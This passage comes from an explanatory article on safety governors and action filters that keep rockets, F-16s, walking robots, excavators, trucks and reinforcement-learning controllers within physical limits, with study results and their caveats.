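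Two pairs of flights show little about reliability, so Santos and colleagues also simulated 500 pairs of landings by an 8-metre rocket, varying the wind, the starting position, the rocket's mass and the direction of its thrust. The rocket left the cone in 458 runs without the governor, by as much as 68.9 metres, and in 286 runs with it, by at most about 1 metre. The governor reduced the median horizontal error from 16.9 to 1.26 metres, but increased the median landing time from 9.6 to 19.0 seconds and the median propellant use from 59 to 90 kilograms.

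According to the proof, the governed rocket should never leave the cone. But the proof neglects aerodynamic forces and spin, and the simulation included both, along with a lag in the engine's response. The comparison also favours the governor because the ungoverned rocket followed a timetable too short to correct its starting error. A slower fixed timetable might have achieved some of the same improvement.

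### Ground collision avoidance in service

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, the action filter behind the 2016 rescue over Arizona, has a much longer record. It uses GPS and a digital terrain map to predict a collision, and takes over at the last instant. Air Combat Command, which oversees the US Air Force's combat aircraft, reports that the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure over 103 flights in development tests that ended in 2010. By 2016 the Air Force had installed it on more than 600 F-16s.

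The Air Force Research Laboratory, which developed the system with Lockheed Martin, credited it with saving 10 aircraft and 11 pilots between its introduction in 2014 and July 2020. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® AI and Autonomy* gives a later count of 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. The F-35 received the system in 2019.

These counts depend on someone's judgement that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed. The Mobility Forum's *Software Saves Lives* (2022) describes three activations of the system on an F-22 between 2016 and 2021. Lockheed Martin considered one a definite save, while the Air Force Safety Center counted all three as saves. A count of saves also omits any crashes the system failed to prevent and any unnecessary recoveries, so it is not a success rate. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths to the kind of crash the system addresses,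 in which a pilot flies a controllable aircraft into the ground.

An AFRL specialist said that the system had "essentially solved" ground collisions for the F-16 versions that carry it. It does not detect other aircraft, so it cannot prevent mid-air collisions, which account for about 24 percent of F-16 losses. In 2017, AFRL successfully flight-tested a system designed to prevent both kinds of collision, but years later that system still lacked a suitable encrypted data link for sharing positions between aircraft.

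The US Navy is now adopting ground collision avoidance too. In its budget request for 2026, quoted in The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025), the Navy stated that the system could have prevented several fatal F/A-18 accidents over two decades. Aviation Week reported in September 2026 that the Navy would begin installing it. A test director quoted by NAVAIR (2025), the Navy's aviation systems command, cautioned that a related system for older Hornets "doesn't replace disciplined flight planning and conduct".

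### Early and late corrections

Intervening at the last instant suits fighter pilots, who have to fly low and manoeuvre hard in training, but drivers in a Princeton experiment preferred earlier and smaller corrections. *Safety with Agency* compared two filters in Assetto Corsa, a realistic racing simulator, with 83 unpaid volunteers who drove with a steering wheel and pedals. One group of 29 had a filter that took over completely at the last moment. Another 29 had a "human-centred" filter, which intervened earlier but made smaller corrections, and 25 had no filter. Everyone drove for five minutes unassisted, ten minutes with their group's filter, if it had one, and five more minutes unassisted. The researchers told all the drivers only that they might receive AI assistance in the middle session.

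Both filters used the same neural network to score how safe each action was, so the groups differed only in how their filter intervened. The last-moment filter worked like the Hamilton-Jacobi filter described earlier, and replaced the driver's steering, throttle and braking only when the best available score fell to zero. The human-centred filter allowed the score to fall by at most 30 percent in one step. If the driver's action would lower it by more than that, the filter checked 2,000 mixtures of that action and the safest one, and applied the acceptable mixture closest to the driver's own action. This resembles the basic governor's search along the line between the last command and the request. With both filters, arrows on the screen showed the direction and size of every correction.

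The human-centred filter intervened during 30.3 percent of the driving time, compared with 19.7 percent for the last-moment filter. But its changes were smaller, averaging 0.184 against 0.305, where steering, throttle and brake each range from −1 to 1. Drivers using the human-centred filter felt more in control than those using the last-moment filter and rated the drive as smoother and more satisfying, and these differences were statistically significant. Their ratings for control and smoothness were not significantly different from those of people who drove without a filter. This suggests that people mind large, sudden changes more than frequent small ones. The simulator did not move, so drivers could see a sudden correction but could not feel the car jolt.

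Despite this preference, drivers with the human-centred filter were not significantly safer than drivers with the last-moment filter. Drivers with the human-centred filter had almost no failures and left the track significantly less often than unassisted drivers, but collision rates did not differ significantly among the three groups. The researchers had avoided training the network to treat the other car as an adversary, because a filter that expected it to swerve into the driver at any moment would have made overtaking impossible.

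Drivers also rated how predictable the assistant's actions were, and the last-moment filter scored significantly worse than no filter. This result is hard to interpret because the unassisted drivers had no assistant to rate, and because answers to the two questions about predictability hardly agreed. Their consistency score was 0.175, whereas researchers usually look for at least 0.7.

When the researchers switched the filters off for the last session, the average lap times of both assisted groups got worse, while those of the unassisted group kept improving. The assisted drivers may have relied on the filters and learned less about driving the track themselves. However, the differences were not statistically significant, and ten minutes of assistance is too short to show how months of it would affect a driver's skill.

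## How can a governor protect a system run by a neural network?

A governor can protect a machine controlled by a neural network without predicting the machine's response exactly. The network may have hundreds of thousands of parameters or many more, and nobody can summarize its behaviour in a short formula. But the governor needs only a bound on how far the system's response can differ from the command. It can then tighten its limits by that amount, as it does for gusts and inaccurate sensors.

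This applies when the network is the controller, as in a robot whose learned policy moves its legs. A network that only sends commands to a conventional controller doesn't need such a bound, because a governor's guarantee holds for any commands.

### A margin for tracking error

The robot in the earlier example had to stay at least 1 metre from a wall, and its barrier condition limited its approach speed to 0.5(*d* − 1). Suppose that a learned walking controller now moves the robot, and that its actual speed always stays within 0.2 m/s of the commanded speed. The governor keeps the actual speed within the old limit by restricting the command to

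$$v \le 0.5(d-1) - 0.2.$$

At 5 metres, the maximum command is 1.8 m/s instead of 2 m/s. If the controller tracks commands perfectly, the robot stops where the maximum command reaches zero, 1.4 metres from the wall and 0.4 metres short of the line. If the robot always walks 0.2 m/s too fast, it approaches the line but never crosses it. Between 1 and 1.4 metres, the maximum command is negative, so the robot has to be able to step backwards.

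The 0.4 metres of lost space is the error bound, 0.2 m/s, divided by the constant 0.5. Doubling that constant would halve the lost space, but the robot would have to brake harder. If the true error were 0.3 m/s, above the assumed bound, the robot could cross the line and drift to within 0.8 metres of the wall.

Some current robots have errors larger than 0.2 m/s. *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) reports velocity tracking errors of 0.30 to 0.38 m/s for a learned humanoid policy. The error grew as the designers enforced limits on joint motion more strictly during training, so a governor would need a larger margin for a robot trained to move more smoothly. The error at a given moment can also exceed these summary figures, so they are not bounds.

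A correct filter can still fail if its commands are carried out imperfectly. In *Model-Informed Safe Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion via Step-to-Step Prediction* (2026), filtering the planned steps of a simulated humanoid called Digit reduced a measure of constraint violations from 1.0 to 0.23. Some violations remained because the controller carrying out the steps might not follow the filtered plan exactly. Training the policy to respect the constraints, without a filter, reduced the measure to 0.13. Combining the two reduced it to zero, but the robot swayed more from side to side and took longer to settle.

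### Where the bound comes from

Training rarely supplies a bound on the error, so an engineer has to obtain one separately. Model-free reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error, without a model of the machine. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) lists the method's guarantees as "none intrinsic".

The simplest way is to run the finished controller in trials not used in its training and record the errors. If the error never exceeds 0.2 m/s in 300 independent trials, the engineer can be 95 percent confident that it would do so in fewer than 1 percent of similar trials. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen, 2026) describes an early method that applied such a test to a learned controller and, if the controller failed, collected more data and retrained it.

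This confidence applies only in conditions like those of the trials. In *Loco-Loco-RL* (2026), a small humanoid broadly followed its velocity commands in tracking tests. On rough ground, it often slowed down or stepped away from places where it might fall, and sometimes ignored the commanded velocity. This behaviour probably protected the robot, but it would invalidate a tracking bound from trials on a flat floor, and a robot stepping away from a ledge might step towards a wall.

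Instead of using one number for all situations, an engineer can train a second model to predict the error from what the robot is doing. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *SHIELD*, did this for a humanoid. From the last four positions and velocity commands, their model predicts a probability distribution for the difference between commanded and actual motion. The filter uses the average of this distribution to correct the command. If the robot tends to walk 0.1 m/s too slowly, for example, the filter adds 0.1 m/s. It uses the spread as a margin:

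$$h(\hat x_{k+1}) - \frac{\lambda}{2}\,e^{\top}\Sigma\,e \ \ge\ \gamma\,h(x_k).$$

Here *h* is the barrier function, $\hat x_{k+1}$ is the average predicted position at the next step, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that limits how fast *h* may shrink. The matrix Σ describes the spread of the errors, *e* points from the obstacle to the robot, and λ bounds the curvature of *h*. The margin is therefore large when the robot's motion towards or away from the obstacle is hard to predict, but sideways uncertainty does not increase the margin.

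An error model can fail without warning in situations missing from its training data. Yang and colleagues trained theirs on about six minutes of walking for each controller, with no obstacles. Their filter also gives the model the operator's original command instead of the filtered one, so when the filter intervenes strongly, the model estimates the error for a command the robot never received.

Reachable-set analysis takes a range of possible inputs and, instead of sampling from it, calculates a range that must contain every output. Suppose an artificial neuron computes 2*a* − *b* and replaces negative results with zero. If *a* lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and *b* between 0.4 and 0.6, the output must lie between 1.2 and 1.8. Repeating this through every layer of the network, and then through a model of the machine, gives a bound on the whole response. *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion*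 (Li, 2026) mentions a related method, FaSTrack, which calculates how far a detailed model of a robot can stray from the simplified model that its planner uses.

Such a bound covers every input in the analysed range, including those that no trial tested. But the computed ranges tend to widen at each layer, so the bound can be too loose to be useful. The analysis also doesn't cover inputs outside that range, and any errors in the model of the machine carry over into the result.

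### Filters on the commands of walking robots

Yang and colleagues tested their filter on a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot 1.32 metres tall and weighing about 40 kilograms, with two walking controllers, the manufacturer's own and one they trained by reinforcement learning. The filter adjusted the commands for forward speed, sideways speed and turning 100 times a second, and the robot detected obstacles with a laser scanner. They liken the design to a reference governor, but it uses a barrier function and does not require knowledge of how the controller or the robot works.

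In tests with a single fixed obstacle, a robot using only a path planner strayed from its planned path and did not stay completely clear of the obstacle. An ordinary barrier filter that ignored tracking errors either let the robot collide or made it so cautious that it took almost twice as long to reach the goal. With the learned error model, the robot passed the obstacle without contact. Outdoors, an operator with a joystick steered the robot straight at people, and the filter steered it away. Yang and colleagues don't state how many hardware trials they ran, so these tests show that the method can work but not how often it fails.

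Yang and colleagues' guarantee is probabilistic. The designer chooses an acceptable risk of leaving the safe set within a certain number of steps, and the filter calculates γ from it. The risks of successive intervals add up, so a 1 percent risk per interval gives a useless bound of 100 percent after 100 intervals. The proof also requires a bound on the errors' variance, which they estimated from their data, and it covers only one obstacle at a time.

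Li also filtered velocity commands to a G1, but with a filter that learns directly from sensor data which situations are safe. Li trained versions that used a camera, a laser scanner (LiDAR) or both in simulation, then tested them on the real robot with a blue bin close to the straight path to the goal. Without a filter, the robot hit the bin in all ten test layouts. Li then refined the filters with data from 157 runs in which a person drove the real robot by remote control. The table gives the share of runs with a collision.

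| Filter | Simulation | Real robot, before refinement | Real robot, after refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.49 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Camera | 0.30 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| LiDAR | 0.20 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Camera and LiDAR | 0.18 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The camera filter did worst on the real robot, probably because simulated images differ from real ones more than simulated distance measurements do. The real layouts were also harder, since in simulation about half the runs without a filter avoided a collision. With ten runs per filter, the difference between 0.2 and 0.1 is one collision. With the LiDAR filter before refinement, the robot collided in three runs, and in two others it avoided the bin but did not finish its route.

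A governor can also predict what a learned controller will do by running a copy of it. *Shield-Loco* (2026) does this for a four-legged robot whose network receives a desired position for each foot. The filter simulates the network and the robot together in a full physics simulator before it sends the positions to the real network. This removes the error of a simplified model, but the simulator can still differ from the real robot and ground.

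### When the network only makes requests

Google's data centres were an early industrial example of a setup in which a separate system checked a neural network's commands. In 2018 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind announced that neural networks were directly adjusting the cooling in several of them. Every five minutes, the networks chose the settings they predicted would use the least energy within the operators' safety limits. The local control system then checked those settings against its own limits before applying them, and could return to conventional rules if something went wrong. Google reported average energy savings of about 30 percent. In 2022 DeepMind researchers described live trials of a successor based on reinforcement learning, which cut energy use by about 9 percent at one commercial facility and 13 percent at another.

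*A safety governor for learning explicit MPC controllers from data* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a full safety guarantee for a system that takes its commands from a neural network. Model predictive control (MPC) can be too slow for a fast robot. A common remedy is to solve its optimization problem in advance for many states and train a network to imitate the solutions. The network is fast, but its small errors can push the system past its limits.

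In their design, the network never drives the machine directly. A simple linear controller does, and the governor chooses the command that makes this controller's action as close as possible to the one the network requested:

$$\min_{u,\,v}\ \|u - u_{\rm net}(x)\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad u = Kx + Mv, \quad (v,x) \in O_\infty.$$

*K* and *M* are the fixed matrices of the linear controller, and $O_\infty$ is the admissible set described earlier.

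Suppose the slider from the earlier example, whose controller pushes with a force of *v* − *x*, must stay below position 4 as well as keep its push to at most 1. If the slider is at 2 and the network specifies a push of 0.6, the governor sets the command to 2.6, which produces that push. If the network specifies a push of 3, the governor sets the command to 3, which limits the push to 1. At position 3.8, a push of 1 would move the slider half a unit, to 4.3, so the governor sets the command to 4. This reduces the push to 0.2, and the slider moves to 3.9.

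Mao and colleagues prove that if the machine starts safely, it stays within its limits on states and actions forever. The proof is the usual one for governors and relies on the governor always being able to repeat its last command. It requires no bound on the network's error, so it holds even for a badly trained network, but it does require an exact linear model with no disturbances. The theorem doesn't establish whether the machine ever reaches its target. To help it get there, the design switches near the target from the network to the linear controller, which is safe there on its own and has no imitation error.

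They simulated a system with two state variables and trained the network on only 100 examples. The governor kept the system within its limits and brought it close to the target. Fifty steps took 1.20 seconds with the network and governor, compared with 8.53 seconds for the original controller, which planned ten steps ahead. But a version of the original controller that planned only one step ahead was about as fast, at 1.21 seconds. The governor also worked from far fewer starting states than the original controller, about as many as a controller planning three steps ahead. In a second simulation, with four state variables and 500 training examples, the system also stayed within its limits and reached the target from the one starting state shown.

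### The excavator

*IL-ACT* (Heydari Shahna, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applies a much simpler governor to a simulated 30-ton excavator. A neural network learned from recordings of human operators and from a program that calculates suitable movements. It outputs a rate of turn for each of four joints: the cab swing, boom, arm and bucket. A conventional feedback controller corrects these rates, and the governor then limits them before the machine receives them.

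The governor works on the position demand, the running record of where each joint is supposed to be. Ten times a second, it limits how fast the demand may move, how quickly that speed may change, and how close the demand may come to the end of the joint's range. For the last of these it calculates a stopping distance:

$$D(s) = T\sum_{n=0}^{\infty} \max(s - n\,a\,T,\ 0),$$

where *s* is the speed of the demand, *a* is the greatest permitted deceleration and *T* is 0.1 seconds. The boom's demand may move at up to 0.4 degrees per second and slow down by 0.5 degrees per second each second. At full speed it needs 0.18 degrees to stop, so the governor starts slowing it when less than that remains. The swing has limits on speed and acceleration but none on position.

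With the network and the feedback correction, the excavator reached all 100 targets, both with and without simulated hydraulic disturbances. In 88 further runs along curved paths, no joint exceeded its operating limits and the governor never reported a fault. But every controller in the comparison used the same governor, so the results don't show what would have happened without it.

The guarantee covers the demand but not the real joints. If the hydraulics lag or overshoot, a joint's position can differ from the one the governor assumes. In the tests with 100 targets, the worst joint was typically off by 0.13 to 0.20 degrees. A swing error of 0.2 degrees would move the tip of the bucket by about 4 centimetres at full reach. A governor could bound this error and subtract the bound from the limits, as in the wall example, but this one does not.

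The guarantee also holds only while some permitted speed exists. None exists if the demand is already moving too fast to stop in the remaining distance. The governor then slows the demand as quickly as the acceleration limit allows and reports a fault, but the demand may still pass the end of its range. None of the limits accounts for people, other obstacles or the excavator tipping over. Heydari Shahna and colleagues have written a plan for tests on a physical machine, but all the results so far come from simulation.

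### Robots that follow instructions in words

A vision-language-action model receives camera images and an instruction such as "put the cup on the shelf", and outputs the movements of a robot. Developers train such models on many tasks at once, so it is hard to foresee every movement they might produce. A safety layer can avoid this difficulty by checking each movement against the robot's surroundings.

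*Your Model Already Knows* (2026) proposes an action filter and describes two earlier ones. Hu and colleagues added a geometric layer that enforces collision limits on the model's actions as the robot moves. Brunke and colleagues left the model unchanged and used barrier functions to enforce limits that depend on what objects are, such as a rule against carrying a full cup over a laptop. *VLSA* (2025) similarly proposes an action filter, a safety layer that its title calls "plug-and-play".

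However, the filter relies on being given the positions of the obstacles. If a camera system fails to detect a glass, the filter will allow a movement that knocks it over, even if its calculations are correct. Rules that depend on what objects are require even more of the perception system, which must also recognize a cup and a laptop. The camera filter in Li's experiment suggests how much reliability can fall when real-world images replace the training images.

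### Networks that need no separate governor

Designers can also build the limits into the network. *Learning Safe-by-Design Neural Network Controllers* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a network whose last layer moves any forbidden action to a point that satisfies all the constraints. The designers train the network with this layer in place, so it can learn to plan around the limits. It also learns how quickly the machine may approach a boundary, which a barrier filter usually fixes in advance with the constant α.

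Zhao and colleagues simulated a point moving around three obstacles. An ordinary network trained with penalties for unsafe actions still broke constraints in 2.67 percent of the test cases, while their network, which had the constraints built in, broke none. On a measure of how far actions departed from the requested ones, their network averaged 226, compared with 379 for a conventional barrier filter with a good choice of α and 1,095 with a poor one. Their network's score varied considerably between training runs, with a standard deviation of 95. In another example, an ordinary network with a filter added afterwards got stuck in a gap between obstacles because the filter intervened too late, while the network with built-in constraints went around.

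The method was modestly faster than the conventional filter, taking 11.3 seconds on a set of tests compared with about 13.6. The ordinary network took 0.44 seconds. The method needs a valid barrier function and an accurate model of the machine, as a barrier filter does. Because the network is trained for particular limits, changing them may require retraining, whereas an engineer can change a governor's limits without changing the controller.

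Alsmeier and colleagues take a different approach and prove that the network is accurate enough to be used alone. They begin with a predictive controller designed to tolerate any error in its actions up to a bound ε. They then train a network to imitate it and show that the network's error never exceeds ε. If *x* is a state and *x*\* is the nearest suitable training example, the error satisfies

$$\|u_{\rm MPC}(x)-u_{\rm net}(x)\| \le (L_{\rm MPC}+L_{\rm net})\,\|x-x^*\| + \varepsilon_D.$$

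The constants $L_{\rm MPC}$ and $L_{\rm net}$ bound how sharply the two controllers' actions can change from one state to another. The largest error on the training examples is $\varepsilon_D$. If the examples are close enough together, the error is small everywhere between them.

They tested this on a simulated chemical reactor with four concentrations to control. With ε set to 10 percent of the action's range, every state had to lie within 0.006 of a training example, which required 6.4 million examples. In 16,000 evaluations, the largest error was less than a fiftieth of the bound, and the reactor stayed within its limits. The network took 0.59 milliseconds per action on average, about 35 times faster than the controller it imitated. Adding a governor that solves an optimization problem at every step would reduce that speed advantage.

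The certificate depends on $L_{\rm MPC}$, which Alsmeier and colleagues estimated from 10,000 sample points, so it would be weaker if the predictive controller's behaviour changed more sharply between those points. The nearest example must also lie in the same smooth region of that behaviour, which close spacing alone does not ensure. The greatest obstacle is that the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the number of state variables. At the same spacing, a system with six variables instead of four would need about 16 billion examples. A humanoid has dozens of joints, each with a position and a speed, so this kind of certificate is far from feasible for it. A governor for the same robot can work with errors in only three quantities: forward speed, sideways speed and rate of turn.

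## Can the limits hold while the governor or the AI is still learning?

Most of the networks described so far had finished learning before a governor had to protect the machine, but some systems have to keep learning while they operate. For example, a truck handles differently with every load, and a reinforcement learner improves by trying actions whose results nobody knows in advance. The limits can hold throughout if the safety argument rests on something that learning doesn't change, such as a bound on disturbances. If the safety argument includes the learned quantity, the guarantee is only as reliable as the bound on that quantity's error.

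### Three kinds of learning governor

A learning reference governor uses experiments to find out which commands are safe, so its designer doesn't need an accurate model of the machine. Kolmanovsky and Li describe three kinds, which differ mainly in whether the experiments may break the limits.

One kind is the classifier mentioned earlier for nonlinear systems, trained on trials labelled safe or unsafe. If there are several classifiers, the governor accepts a command when any one of them certifies it as safe, so one wrong classifier can let an unsafe command through. The method needs examples of unsafe behaviour, so the trials usually run in a simulator.

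Another kind of governor learns from its own violations, starting with an estimate of the safe set and tightening it whenever the machine breaks a limit. This is reasonable when a violation does little harm, as with an engine misfire. In *Learning reference governor for cycle-to-cycle combustion control with misfire avoidance*, Maldonado Puente, Li and colleagues applied a learning governor to a petrol engine that feeds some of its exhaust gas back into the intake. If the throttle closes too quickly when the car slows down, too little fresh air remains in the intake for the diluted mixture to burn. According to Kolmanovsky and Li, the governor learned on a running engine to slow the closing of the throttle just enough to prevent misfires. They don't say how many misfires this took, so their account doesn't show how fast the method learns.

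Nobody would want to teach a governor about truck rollovers this way. The remaining kind stays within the limits both during and after learning.

### A cap on the overshoot

Liu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning Reference Governor*, base this kind of governor on two quantities. The first, *d*(*v*), is the distance from the machine's resting output under the present command *v* to the nearest limit. The second, *D*, is the farthest that the output would ever move from that resting value if the command changed by δ*v* and the state started δ*x* away from rest. The governor allows a change of command only if

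$$D(v,\delta v,\delta x) \le d(v).$$

An output that never moves farther than the distance to the nearest limit cannot cross any limit.

The governor doesn't know *D* in advance, but it can measure *D* for each change it tries. It also assumes a Lipschitz constant *L*, a cap on how much *D* can differ between two similar situations. If *z* stands for the combination (*v*, δ*v*, δ*x*) and $D_i$ is the overshoot measured in situation $z_i$, then *D* can be no larger than

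$$\bar D(z) = \min\Bigl\{\,L\,\|(\delta v,\delta x)\|,\ \min_i\bigl(D_i + L\,\|z-z_i\|\bigr)\Bigr\}.$$

The first term applies even before any experiments, because an undisturbed machine whose command doesn't change has no overshoot. The governor uses $\bar D$ in place of *D*.

Suppose a machine's output rests 3 units below its limit. The output always peaks at 1.2 times the change in the command, so the largest safe change is 2.5, but the governor is not given this ratio. The designer assumes that *L* is 2, and every experiment starts from the same resting point. At first the governor allows a change of only 1.5, because 2 × 1.5 = 3. The output then peaks at 1.8, which leaves 1.2 units to spare, so the governor can allow 0.6 more next time. The permitted change grows from 1.5 to 2.1, 2.34 and 2.44, and approaches 2.5 without the output ever crossing the limit.

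If the designer had assumed an *L* of 4, the first four permitted changes would have been 0.75, 1.28, 1.64 and 1.90. Liu and colleagues also found in simulations that a more cautious constant slowed the learning. An *L* of 1, which is below the true value, would have allowed a first change of 3, and the output would have peaked 0.6 units beyond the limit in the first experiment.

The guarantee therefore depends on knowing a valid *L* before learning begins. Liu and colleagues give formulas for stable linear systems and suggest using the logarithmic norm, described earlier, for nonlinear systems with a known model. Without a model, an engineer has to estimate *L* from experience or sample responses, and samples can miss the conditions in which the overshoot changes most sharply. The proof also holds under a weaker assumption, in which the cap grows with a root of the distance between two situations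 instead of the distance itself. This covers machines whose overshoot rises steeply after a very small change.

The rule is also cautious because it ignores the direction in which the output moves. In the example, a change of −3 would move the output away from its limit, but the governor would still reject it because the output would move by 3.6 units. The operator would have to wait while the governor made the change in stages.

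The governor also needs *d*(*v*) for each command beforehand, which an engineer can find by letting the machine settle at a range of commands. The time for observing each response must also be set in advance, since a peak could come late. Liu and colleagues prove that if these assumptions hold and the machine starts safely, it stays within its limits during and after learning, and a suitable constant command takes full effect in finite time. Kolmanovsky and Li add that the operator can stop the learning at any point and put the machine to work. Stopping earlier makes the governor more conservative without making it less safe.

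Liu and colleagues applied the method to fuel trucks, for which rollover is the most common kind of accident. The tanks are usually only partly full, so the fuel sloshes when the truck turns. Baffles inside the tank reduce the sloshing but can't eliminate it, and no accurate model of it is fast enough to run on board. The governor limits the steering angle to keep too much of the truck's weight from shifting onto the wheels on one side. In simulations that represented the fuel as a swinging pendulum, the governor prevented rollover in a variety of conditions, including sudden turns and a standard manoeuvre in which the driver steers one way, then the other, and holds the wheel there. On a real truck, someone would first have to measure how close it comes to tipping in a range of steady turns.

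The governor has to compare each new situation with its stored measurements, which accumulate as it learns. A separate version of the truck governor stored what it had learned in a neural network instead. Liu and colleagues warn that this version may lose the strict guarantee, because the network only approximates the measurements.

### Models identified during operation

A governor can also make its usual predictions with a learned model of the machine. In *Constraint Enforcement via Reference Governor in Dynamic Mode Adaptive Control* (2026), the controller fits a linear model to its measurements and updates it at every step. The governor uses the latest model to simulate the next 200 steps for each of 21 candidate commands, then searches more finely around the best one.

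A new model may show that the last command was unsafe, so the governor can no longer fall back on it. If the search finds that every command leads to a violation, the governor applies the one with the smallest predicted violation. This is sensible, but the prediction comes from the same model whose errors may have caused the problem.

The paper tests the method on three simulated systems: a linear one with two state variables, a nonlinear oscillator, and a 100-variable model of a flowing fluid in which the controller could measure only part of the state. In the linear example, one variable had to stay at or below 1. The governor brought it up to that limit, and the system's main output settled at the highest value the limit allowed. The paper describes the work as a preliminary investigation and does not prove that the limits will hold. The early steps are the riskiest because the model is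 then based on very little data.

More data reduces a model's error but never removes it. Wabersich and colleagues write the true behaviour of a machine as the sum of three parts:

$$f_{\rm true}(x,u) = f(x,u) + f_l(x,u) + e_l(x,u).$$

Here *f* is the engineer's original model, $f_l$ is a correction learned from data, and $e_l$ is the error that remains. Measurements from a Segway illustrate one source of this error. Learning the correction requires rates of change, but the available data contained only the machine's states. Subtracting successive measurements amplifies their noise, and smoothing the data first removes some of the real movement along with the noise. In the Segway example, direct subtraction produced nearly twice as much total error as differentiating a well-smoothed curve. Smoothing cannot recover rapid movements that happened between two measurements.

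A safety filter therefore needs a margin for $e_l$. Some designers choose one by hand, for example by keeping the machine within 90 percent of its limits and adjusting that figure until violations stop. This shows little about conditions they didn't test. Designers who know enough about the machine to prove a bound on the error can use that bound to set a better-founded margin. A third option is to use a probabilistic model, such as a Gaussian process, which predicts a range of responses that widens farther from the data.

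### Learned barrier and value functions

Instead of learning how the machine moves, a neural network can learn which states are safe, for example by approximating the value function *V* from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. For a machine that updates at regular steps, this function satisfies

$$V(x) = \min\Bigl\{\,h(x),\ \max_u V\bigl(f(x,u)\bigr)\Bigr\}.$$

A state is only as safe as the worse of its present margin *h* and the best state the machine can reach next. Training a network to satisfy this equation at many sampled states avoids the large grids the usual calculation needs.

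The network's errors then become errors in the safety limit. For the robot that must stop at least 1 metre from a wall, the exact function is *d* − 1 − ½*s*². If the network overestimates it by 0.3 everywhere, the filter brakes too late and the robot stops 0.3 metres past its limit. A filter that intervenes when the network's output falls to 0.3 would correct this, but the designer would need to know the largest error in any state the robot might reach.

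Such errors tend to be worst in situations unlike the training data. Kang (2022), in *Keeping learning-based control safe by regulating distributional shift*, describes a barrier function that keeps a learned controller close to its data. If *P*(*x*, *u*) is the density of the training data around a state and action, the function *G* satisfies

$$G(x,u) = \max\Bigl\{-\log P(x,u),\ \min_{u'} G\bigl(f(x,u),u'\bigr)\Bigr\}.$$

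A large value of *G* means that the machine will be forced into an unfamiliar situation, now or later. Suppose a designer sets a minimum density of 0.1. A drone's next action has a density of 0.5, but everything it could do afterwards passes through a region with a density of 0.01. A filter that checks only the present density would allow the action, while a filter based on *G* would reject it.

Kang and colleagues tested the method on a simulated one-legged hopping robot, a lunar lander and blood glucose control. It performed better than filters that checked the density of only one step. The hopping robot fell over when the minimum density was set too low and stood still when it was set too high.

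The function *G* is learned from the same data, so it too can be wrong in unfamiliar situations. Kang reports a proof that some guarantee still holds despite these errors, though the guarantee weakens as they grow. Staying close to the data is also a different goal from staying within physical limits. If the data come from reckless driving, a filter that keeps the car close to them will allow reckless driving.

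### Why 99 percent per step is a weak guarantee

Models that express their uncertainty as a probability usually lead to guarantees about single steps, like the chance constraints described earlier. If each step is independently safe with probability *p*, a run of *N* steps has no violations with probability $p^N$. At 99 percent per step, a run of 100 steps has about a 37 percent chance of staying safe throughout.

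| Probability that one step is safe | 100 steps all safe | 10,000 steps all safe |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | practically 0 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 0.005% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 37% |
| 99.9999% | 99.99% | 99% |

A filter that updates ten times a second takes 10,000 steps in less than 17 minutes, and reinforcement learning can take millions of steps.

The errors of a learned model are rarely independent, which makes the per-step figure even harder to interpret. A racing car might take 100 steps to complete a lap. If the model is wrong about one bend, the car might break a limit for one step at that bend on every lap. It would be safe in 99 percent of its steps, but every lap would include a violation. If the model is instead wrong only in the rain, and it rains on one lap in a hundred, the car might break a limit at every step of that lap. The per-step figure would be the same, but 99 percent of laps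 would be free of violations.

A designer who wants whole runs to be safe, but doesn't know how errors at different steps are related, can divide the permitted risk by the number of steps. A 1 percent risk over 10,000 steps allows a risk of one in a million at each step, and few learned models have enough data to show that their risk is that low.

### Reinforcement learning behind a filter

A reinforcement learner has to try actions to find out how good they are. The usual way to discourage dangerous actions is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the learner breaks a limit. Fang and colleagues point out that the learner then has to break limits to learn about them. It can also keep breaking them after training, either because its estimates are wrong or because it maximizes average reward. For example, an action that gains 2 points each time but carries a 1 percent risk of losing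 100 still gains 1 point on average, so a perfectly trained learner would choose it.

An action filter, which computer scientists often call a shield, can prevent these violations. Its guarantee doesn't depend on the learner, so the same filter works even if the learner changes at every step or chooses actions at random.

A command governor can also protect an AI that is still learning, but only if the AI is learning which commands to give. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Robust Action Governor* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) notes that the controller carrying out those commands has to stay fixed, because the governor's predictions depend on it. A command governor therefore suits an AI learning to plan routes, while an action filter suits one learning to steer.

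Fang and colleagues simulated a system whose position, speed and action all had limits. A disturbance between −1 and 1 depended on the position in a way the original controller didn't account for. Their filter, the action governor described earlier, required only that the disturbance stay in that range. A learner behind the filter built a model of the disturbance and used it to choose better actions. Average performance improved as learning proceeded, and the system ended up much closer to its target than before without ever breaking a limit. The designers had given the learner's model terms of the right mathematical form for this disturbance. The safety result doesn't depend on that help, but the example is weak evidence of how well the learner would model an unfamiliar disturbance.

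### Training with and without a filter

In their cruise-control simulation, Li and colleagues trained the same learner with and without a filter to follow another car. At speeds of 5 m/s or more, the headway, which is the time the following car would need to cover the gap at its current speed, had to stay between 1 and 2 seconds, and the reward was highest at 1.5 seconds. At lower speeds, the gap itself had to stay between 5 and 10 metres, with the highest reward at 7.5 metres. The following car could speed up or slow down at no more than 3 m/s². The filter allowed for the lead car speeding up or slowing down at up to 1.5 m/s².

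The learner used Q-learning, which estimates the total future reward of each action in each state and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. Over 20 repetitions, the learner without a filter broke the limits often at first and still did so occasionally after training. With the filter, it never broke them, learned faster, and had less variable reward. Both versions followed the car ahead satisfactorily by the end.

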